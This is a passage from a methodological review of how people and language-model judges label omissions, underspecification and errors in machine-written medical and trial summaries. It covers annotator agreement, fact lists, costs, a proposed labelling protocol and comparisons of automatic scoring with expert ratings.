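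Adjudication did not settle every case either. Two practitioners judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat the adjudicators' verdicts as another point of view, not the final truth. They also warn that tighter guidelines might make annotators more consistent by defining errors too narrowly.

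Among the first-pass annotators, medical professionals caught 12% of the errors, as judged by practitioners, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. The groups judged different sections, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that looking things up may matter more than training.

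The researchers also applied their method to *MedExpert*, an existing collection of chatbot answers with expert labels. Practitioners found errors in 78% of the adjudicated sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed. Some of these errors were outside the original project's scope, such as a misclassified cheese in advice about diet during pregnancy. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus.

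Trial summaries are easier to check than chatbot answers because the abstract contains the facts an annotator needs, the summary is short, and the form covers each element in turn. Annotators probably miss a smaller share of the errors in them, so the 20% figure should not be applied to trial summaries. Two annotators who overlook the same error still raise the measured agreement, though, and only a further search can find that error.

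Joseph and colleagues found some evidence that finding a problem is also harder than judging it in trial summaries. Agreement between their annotators (kappa) was 0.65 on which sentences contained added information and 0.86 on whether the 48 additions both had found were true.

### Agreement on omissions and unsupported statements

Omissions should be harder to agree on than false statements, because the summary contains no text for annotators to mark. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison in *CARE*, a system for flagging faults in medical summaries. Two clinicians independently annotated 46 documents and their machine-written summaries. Each counted a source sentence as an omission if they considered it important and could not find it in the summary.

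| Type of document | Fault | Marked by clinician 1 | Marked by clinician 2 | Marked by both | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Unsupported sentence | 32 | 28 | 24 | 80% |
| Consultations | Omission | 27 | 31 | 21 | 72% |
| Hospital stays | Unsupported sentence | 12 | 6 | 4 | 44% |
| Hospital stays | Omission | 264 | 259 | 222 | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | Unsupported sentence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
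| Chest X-rays | Omission | 4 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

For hospital stays, the clinicians agreed much better on omissions than on unsupported sentences, though they marked few unsupported sentences. For consultations, they agreed slightly better on unsupported sentences. The X-ray reports had too few faults to compare. The results don't support a general rule that omissions are harder to agree on.

The procedure may explain why. The clinicians judged whether each sentence in the source was important and whether the summary covered it, rather than being asked whether "anything important" was missing. The form therefore had a place to record every possible omission.

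The paper also gives agreement scores of 0.98 to 0.99 for factual support, far higher than the figures in the table. Those scores measure agreement on which sentences are supported, and about 95% of sentences are. Bedi and colleagues note this and recommend the figures for errors as more informative.

In a separate test, three clinicians looked for important content missing from summaries. Without assistance, they took 11.4 minutes per review and found 50.4% of the omissions. GPT-5 had determined what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have noticed some of the omissions they didn't report and judged them unimportant. Even so, one careful reading by an expert is unlikely to find everything.

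### Workers who marked too much

Annotators can also find errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 online workers to check a language model's one-line hotel descriptions against longer descriptions of the same hotels. They ran three pilot studies, hired only native English speakers with good records, and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check described a hotel in Dubai as having views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks.

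Experts at the company then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the source, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements.

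Annotators with medical training should do better on clinical trials than the annotators did on hotel advertising, but they can still easily miss a number in a dense abstract. Adding annotators and counting every error that any of them marks would catch more real errors, but it would also count more correct text as wrong, because annotators over-mark. It is safer to have someone check each mark before counting it.

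### Fact lists, questions, reasons and marked passages

**Fact lists.** A fact list gives annotators the actual details in each source, whereas the critical descriptors described earlier give only the kinds of detail to look for. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Consultation Checklists*, using notes of doctors' consultations. One clinician listened to each recording and listed every fact discussed. After two practice tasks and a meeting to resolve their differences, three other clinicians marked each fact as present in or absent from a machine-written note, and each item in the note as correct or incorrect.

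An earlier study had asked clinicians to do much the same from the recording alone. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for both:

| | No list, number of faults | With list, number of faults | With list, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 0.374 | 0.969 | 0.739 |
| Incorrect items | 0.541 | 0.726 | 0.672 |

The studies used different consultations and different numbers of annotators, so the list may not explain all of the gain. The gain was largest for missing facts, which fits the results for omissions in *CARE*. The last two columns show that people can agree on how many facts are missing while disagreeing about which ones, so a project should compare labels item by item.

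Annotators who use a list can still disagree about which facts matter. The three clinicians' alpha was only 0.522 when they classified items as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Lists also vary depending on who writes them. When two clinicians listed the facts in the same ten consultations, 93.7% of one clinician's items appeared in the other's lists, but only 78.3% of the other's items appeared in the first clinician's. Savkov and colleagues acknowledge that a list makes judgements more uniform but somewhat less accurate, because it can leave out a nuance that was in the recording. If the list for the drug A trial omitted the stage of kidney disease, annotators who relied on it would agree closely but all make the same mistake.

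Otmakhova and colleagues preferred a yes/no scale because small errors can be dangerous, but there is little evidence that this format makes answers more consistent. *GENIE* (2021), a system for standardising human evaluation of generated text, compared yes/no answers with a five-point scale on a question-answering task. Results were broadly stable from day to day with both formats, and slightly more stable with the five-point scale.

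What a question asks probably matters more than its answer format. "Does the summary mention the comparator?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is the comparator adequate?", though both are yes/no questions. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a way to find badly worded questions. A person and several language models answer the same checklist about the same studies, and the researchers revise the items that cause disagreement. Someone still has to read each disagreement, since it may come from a model's mistake rather than the wording.

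Written reasons let an adjudicator see whether two annotators read the text differently or disagree about what counts as an error. If one writes "kidney disease not mentioned" and the other writes "kidney disease not needed for patients", both noticed the omission, and the instructions need to say whether it counts. But reasons can also persuade, as the practitioners' changes of mind in Cecil and Freedman's study suggest, so an adjudicator should record a verdict before reading them.

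Joseph and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark where each element appeared in the summary, because the work was already slow. They acknowledge that marking the passages would have helped to explain the vague cases. However, marked passages are a poor basis for measuring agreement, because two people who notice the same error often select different words. In the hotel study, the overlap between the passages marked by two groups of workers was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was lower when a match also required the same type of error.

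Marking the *source* is probably more useful, because annotators must then find the fact before they judge it. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* is the plan for a randomised trial of software for marking the source of data that people copy from trial reports into systematic reviews. It cites an estimate that about 30% of items contain some discrepancy when one person works alone, regardless of experience. The trial also compares having a second person check the first person's work with having both people extract the data independently and then resolve their differences.

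### Time and cost

Shaib and colleagues hired three annotators through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid them a little over $3,700 in total. Each spent up to 33.3 hours on the 100 single-trial items. The synthesis task took up to 12.5 hours per person for 50 reviews. It isn't clear whether the $3,700 includes that task. If it doesn't, the cost was about $37 an hour, or $12 per trial for each annotator.

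Annotators' pay varies widely. Joseph and colleagues paid their students €12 an hour, while Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 and fact-checkers $30. Fact lists add to the cost because they take time to write. Each list in Savkov and colleagues' study took about an hour and contained an average of 56 items for a ten-minute consultation. A list for a trial abstract should take much less time, because the abstract is already written and few details are required. The same list can be used to check summaries of that trial by any number of models.

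### A protocol for 100 trial summaries

The following plan combines these measures for a project with 100 summaries, each of a different trial, two annotators with medical training, and an adjudicator. Nobody has tested the combination, and the times are estimates.

1. Name the reader, for example prescribers, and write rules for borderline wordings such as "patients", drug classes and rounded numbers.
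2. Write a fact list for each abstract before anyone reads the summary. Each annotator writes half the lists and checks the other half. Both can correct a list later if they find a mistake.
3. Practise on ten extra summaries, discuss the disagreements and revise the rules. Repeat with ten more, then stop changing the rules.
4. Have both annotators label all 100 summaries independently. They judge the four elements, the results and any added statements, which makes 600 judgements each. For every fault they record its type and severity, a short reason and the relevant passage.
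5. Calculate agreement from these labels, before any discussion, and keep the table of counts for each question.
6. Search again for overlooked faults, with a language model or a third reader.
7. Send the adjudicator all disagreements, all new candidates and a random sample of the labels on which the annotators agreed. The adjudicator should not know why an item is there, and should decide before reading any reasons.
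8. Have a second adjudicator repeat some of these decisions, and publish the original labels alongside the final ones.

Suppose one summary for prescribers reads: "In adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes, 10 mg of drug A daily for 26 weeks lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points more than metformin. It does not cause severe hypoglycaemia and protects the kidneys." The labels might develop like this:

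| Question | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Next step | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Underspecified | Correct | Adjudicated as a disagreement | Underspecified |
| Intervention | Correct | Correct | None | Correct |
| Comparator | Correct | Correct | Flagged in the second search | Inaccurate |
| Outcome | Correct | Correct | Adjudicated in the random sample | Correct |
| Results | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | None | Inaccurate |
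| Added statements | Unsupported | Unsupported | None | Unsupported |

The annotators agree on five of the six questions, but one of the five shared labels is wrong. Discussing their disagreement about the population would not have revealed this error.

The random sample gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain undetected. Suppose that after the second search, 400 judgements have been marked as correct by both annotators and questioned by nobody. The adjudicator checks 50 of them and finds two faults. That rate of 4% suggests about 16 faults in the 400, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 55. A larger sample would narrow the interval.

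If the adjudicator also reviews 90 disagreements, 40 new candidates and ten faults on which the annotators agreed, the work adds up as follows:

| Task | Time allowed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lists for 120 abstracts | 15 minutes each, including the check | 30 |
| Practice on 20 summaries | 15 minutes each for two annotators | 10 |
| Two discussions | One hour each for two annotators | 4 |
| Labelling 100 summaries | 15 minutes each for two annotators | 50 |
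| Adjudicating 190 judgements | 4 minutes each | 13 |
| Repeating 45 of them | 4 minutes each | 3 |
| Total | | 110 |

At $37 an hour, this would cost about $4,100, not counting the second search or the time to write the rules. A team that can't afford this should label fewer summaries before dropping the second annotator or the second search. Labeling only 60 summaries would make the estimates less precise, but without a second annotator or a second search, the team couldn't tell how many faults it had missed.

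## Whether software can apply the categories

People need about 110 hours to label 100 summaries carefully, so anyone who regularly tests new models would like software to do the work. Programs that score summaries have existed for years, and language models can now answer the same questions that annotators do. Both are better at finding false statements than at finding missing or underspecified elements.

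### Why sentence-by-sentence checks give omissions no score

Many scoring programs estimate whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. AlignScore, one of the programs that Joseph and colleagues tested, compares each summary sentence with chunks of the abstract, keeps the best match for each, and averages the results. The average covers only the sentences the model wrote, so leaving out the comparator doesn't lower the score, and deleting a doubtful sentence can raise it. Vague wording isn't penalized either, because the abstract of the drug A trial fully supports "patients took drug A".

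To find an omission, a program has to start from the source. It can extract the four elements from the abstract and the summary and compare them. If the summary leaves out the abstract's "placebo", its comparator field will be empty. The program can also split both texts into single facts and calculate precision and recall, as Jung and colleagues did for the conclusions of reviews.

Suppose a prescriber needs eight facts about the elements of the drug A trial: age 65 or over, type 2 diabetes, stage 3 kidney disease, drug A, 10 mg daily, 26 weeks, placebo and HbA1c. Two summaries would score as follows, with precision as the share of the summary's facts that the source supports and recall as the share of the eight facts that the summary contains:

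| Summary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug A lowered HbA1c in people with type 2 diabetes." | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| "In adults aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease, 10 mg of drug A daily for 26 weeks lowered HbA1c more than metformin." | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

Precision alone favours the short summary, which omits five of the eight facts. Recall detects missing facts but doesn't distinguish omissions from errors, so both summaries lose the same credit for "placebo", although one omits the comparator and the other gets it wrong. To assign the PICO labels, a program has to combine precision and recall for each element and check whether the summary omits the required fact, states it more vaguely or replaces it with something false.

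### Automatic ratings compared with expert ratings

Joseph and colleagues compared the output of four older scoring programs and four language models with their experts' ratings of 345 summaries. The language models received much the same instructions as the experts. GPT-4 did the task in two ways. In one, it read the whole abstract and summary and rated each element. In the other, it quoted the elements from both texts, then rated the summary from the quotations alone.

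The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely a program's ranking of the summaries matches the experts' ranking. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Each older program produces only one score per summary, so the same score is used for every element.

| Element | Best older program | GPT-4, whole texts | GPT-4, elements extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
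| Population | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.377 |
| Intervention | 0.232 | 0.233 | 0.222 |
| Comparator | 0.177 | 0.506 | 0.575 |
| Outcome | 0.228 | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| Results | 0.248 | 0.561 | 0.506 |

None of the other three language models (Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral) scored above 0.15 on any row.

Extracting the elements first helped most with comparators and a little less with populations. It made almost no difference for interventions and outcomes, and it made the ratings of results worse. According to the paper's text, whole texts worked better for populations, but its figures contradict this. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and gains of 0.05 to 0.07 could be partly due to chance.

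The method may have helped with missing comparators because an empty field makes them obvious. For results, Joseph and colleagues suggest that the quotations left out context the model needed. Interventions may have been hard to improve on because the experts rated most of them highly, which left few differences to rank.

Even the weak correlations of the older programs may overstate how well they judge summaries. AlignScore averaged 0.88 on Alpaca's summaries and 0.61 on Llama-2's. The experts also rated Alpaca highest, so a program that only recognised copied text would have correlated with their ratings to some extent.

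The models' written reasons are more informative about omissions. In one case, GPT-4's response noted that the summary did not mention "adult" patients or the type of hospital, but described neither as crucial. Mistral sometimes described the abstract instead of the summary. An expert had noted that one summary did not clearly mention its population at all, but Mistral rated the population as accurate and listed 16 patients with their eye conditions, all taken from the abstract. Llama-2 was too strict with a summary whose population the expert considered accurate, marking it down for lacking details such as race and socioeconomic status. The prompt asked for "important demographic information" without listing any, so it left each model to determine which details were important.

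GPT-4's average ratings were nevertheless close to the experts' and ranked the three summarising models in the same order. A judge like this can be good enough to rank models but unreliable on any single summary. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4 distinguished vague elements from wrong ones, because the rating scale combined vagueness with slight inaccuracy.

### Overlap with an expert's conclusion

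Wang and colleagues scored summaries of many trials by comparing each machine-written summary with the review's own conclusion. A small language model marked the phrases in both texts that named a population, intervention or outcome. Two phrases matched if they had the same label and one contained the other. The score was the number of matching phrases divided by the number of marked phrases in the review's conclusion.

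This score had a correlation of 0.358 with the experts' judgements of whether the elements agreed. The correlation was −0.010 for ROUGE, which counts shared words, and 0.022 for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Of the six summarising systems, the one that experts ranked last on the three elements came second by ROUGE, and the one they ranked first came fifth.

A correlation of 0.358 is still too low for judging single summaries, partly because of how the score matches phrases. "Adults" matches "adults with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease" because the longer phrase contains it, so an underspecified population counts as correct. "Wisdom teeth" does not match "third molars", so a good plain-language substitute counts as an omission. The score also leaves out the comparator, and it requires an expert's summary, which rarely exists for a new trial.

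Word overlap is sometimes informative. Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, found correlations of 0.59 for ROUGE and 0.56 for BERTScore with experts' ratings of factuality. They compared summaries with the source documents, whereas Wang and colleagues compared them with a reference summary. Copying sentences from the source raises a summary's overlap with it, and copied sentences are seldom false.

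### Language models as judges in 2025 and 2026

Hsu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to simulate two experts who rated summaries of medical studies on a five-point scale for coverage, factuality and coherence. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and its weighted kappa with the experts was 0.50 for coverage, 0.35 for factuality and 0.04 for coherence.

The figure for factuality is doubtful. GPT-4's published average scores for coverage and factuality are identical in every row, so either it gave both questions the same ratings or someone copied a column by mistake. The experts seem to have penalised omissions when they rated factuality. They had to judge whether a summary accurately reflected "the meaning and details" of individual studies, and they gave the lowest average, 2.30 out of 5, to the abstracts by Cochrane's own reviewers, which condense dozens of studies and can't include the details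 of each.

A newer model did much better at judging single facts. Jung and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini with two doctors before using it to score AI agents. In the first test, the model and the doctors labelled facts from machine-written conclusions as supported, not supported or contradicted by the review. Average kappa was 0.512 between the model and the doctors, and 0.519 between the doctors. In the second, they decided whether the conclusion contained a required fact, and the figures were 0.695 and 0.658. The model therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, at least on the 129 and 119 facts in the two tests.

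Neither set of labels includes "underspecified". If the required fact is that participants had stage 3 kidney disease and the conclusion gives only "kidney disease", the judge has to call the fact present or absent. The good agreement shows that current models can apply two or three clear labels to one fact at a time, but it leaves open whether they can identify the cases in between.

### Finding what a text leaves out

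The most direct test of whether LLM judges find omissions used notes of medical consultations rather than trial summaries. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. Judges built on a GPT model scored the flawed and intact versions separately.

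Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an addition or alteration (counting ties as half). For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When Fox and colleagues told yes-or-no judges to check for completeness as well, the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones. Voting among repeated answers and automatically rewriting the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

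Their explanation is that a judge can point to a false statement but has nothing to examine when asked whether anything is missing. They therefore had a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contained each one. This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt with the same instructions, run with more computation for reasoning, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact notes. Both are clear improvements, but even the single prompt missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

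Partial omissions were harder to detect than complete ones. The best of the eight original designs ranked 69% of pairs correctly when the fact was missing entirely, but 61% when a fragment remained. A remaining fragment resembles an element labelled "underspecified" under PICO, so underspecified elements may also be harder for a judge to detect than missing ones.

These rates may not apply directly to trial summaries. The eight designs ran with reasoning switched off to keep costs realistic, and one did better with a Gemini model. An abstract is also much shorter than a consultation and has a more predictable structure. Fox and colleagues use one of the tested judges commercially in their own evaluations, which gives them a stake in the subject, though that judge also did poorly on omissions.

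Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, come closer to a label for underspecification. They had GPT-5 mini compare each sentence in a patient's hospital notes with the clinician's summary of the stay and choose one of three labels:

- **not related**, if the sentence supports nothing in the summary;
- **indirectly related**, if it supports a statement in the summary but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks;
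- **directly included**, if the summary states the same fact.

The label "indirectly related" covers the typical underspecified detail, such as a drug named without its dose. On 300 sentences, weighted kappa was 0.454 and 0.414 between the model and each of two clinicians, and 0.647 between the clinicians. The model agreed with the clinicians noticeably less than they agreed with each other, which was not the case in the test with two or three clear-cut labels.

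The "indirectly related" label was also very common. The model applied it to 30.5% of 2.9 million sentences and labelled only 5.9% directly included. Clinicians mostly summarise by leaving out detail, so a program that reported every lost detail would make the few that matter hard to find. Lin and colleagues avoid this by training another model on past summaries to predict which sentences a clinician would include. Their system then reports only important sentences that the new summary doesn't reflect at all. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 candidates per summary as real omissions, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline in which a language model judged importance. But because the system treats "indirectly related" sentences as covered, it does not report underspecified details.

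### Incomplete outcomes in trial registrations

Software has been most successful at finding missing details in trial registries, where the required details are fixed in advance. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) tested whether three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, could detect incompletely defined outcomes in registrations. The researchers wrote separate prompts for the parts of the definition, such as the measurement, the metric and the cutoff. Each prompt had detailed rules, permitted answers including "not reported", and worked examples. The final answer was the one that at least two of the three models gave.

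On 538 outcomes registered before the trials began, the method found 91% of the incomplete ones (its sensitivity), and 98% of the outcomes it flagged were incomplete (its positive predictive value). However, 87% of the outcomes were incomplete, so flagging every one would have been right 87% of the time. Many of the gaps were also simple omissions of the variable type (whether researchers would treat the values as continuous or categorical), which only about 22% of the definitions gave.

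By the latest versions of the registrations, investigators had filled most of the gaps, leaving about a quarter of the outcomes incomplete. Sensitivity fell to 0.67, and the published rates imply that about one flag in five would have been false. Summaries by good models probably resemble these later registrations more than the early ones, because most of their elements are adequate and the remaining gaps are less obvious.

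The same study separated changes in how complete an outcome's definition was from changes in the definition itself, across versions of a registration. If an early version gives HbA1c at week 26, a later version with no time point is less complete, while one that gives week 12 has changed the definition. These two kinds of change closely parallel the categories underspecified and inaccurate. The models agreed with human raters on the kind of change for 88% to 97% of outcomes, depending on the part of the definition. Most changes in completeness added detail, though, so the models may have had few chances to recognise a loss.

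Human raters also saw one model's answers while making their own judgements, which could have raised agreement. The models were comparing two entries in the same technical format and did not have to decide whether "blood sugar" was specific enough for a patient.

### Whether a list of required details helps

An explicit list probably makes underspecification easier for software to detect. In the work on consultation notes, only listing facts and checking them one by one produced usable detection. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to the separate verdict on each fact. In the registration study, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the full worked examples from the prompts. Defining each part of an outcome before comparing versions also worked better than comparing the versions directly, except for time points.

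The list of facts has to be short and relevant. One method that Fox and colleagues tried extracted about 62 facts per consultation without checking their importance, and it flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. Models can't easily fix this by rating importance for themselves. Two models that graded the same details agreed with a kappa of only 0.177, compared with 0.662 for a different pair that followed written rules.

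For trial summaries, a program could check each item on an annotator's fact list and derive the PICO label by rule. Take the summary "In older people with type 2 diabetes, 10 mg of drug A a day for 26 weeks lowered HbA1c more than metformin", written for prescribers:

| Element | Verdicts on the required details | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Age: less specific; type 2 diabetes: stated; stage 3 kidney disease: absent | Underspecified |
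| Intervention | Drug, dose and duration: stated | Correct |
| Comparator | Placebo: contradicted | Inaccurate |
| Outcome | HbA1c at week 26: stated | Correct |

The program would also have to check the summary's statements against the abstract, because checking a fact list won't reveal an invented detail such as "women".

No published study appears to have tested this procedure, or any current model that assigns separate labels for missing, underspecified and inaccurate elements in trial summaries. The nearest comparison with experts on all four elements is still the 2024 one, which used GPT-4 and merged labels. A useful test would give the same model the same summaries with and without a fact list, and compare its labels with those of experts who had agreed on the intended reader beforehand. It would need to report results for each label separately, because a model that never used "underspecified"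 could still agree with the experts most of the time.
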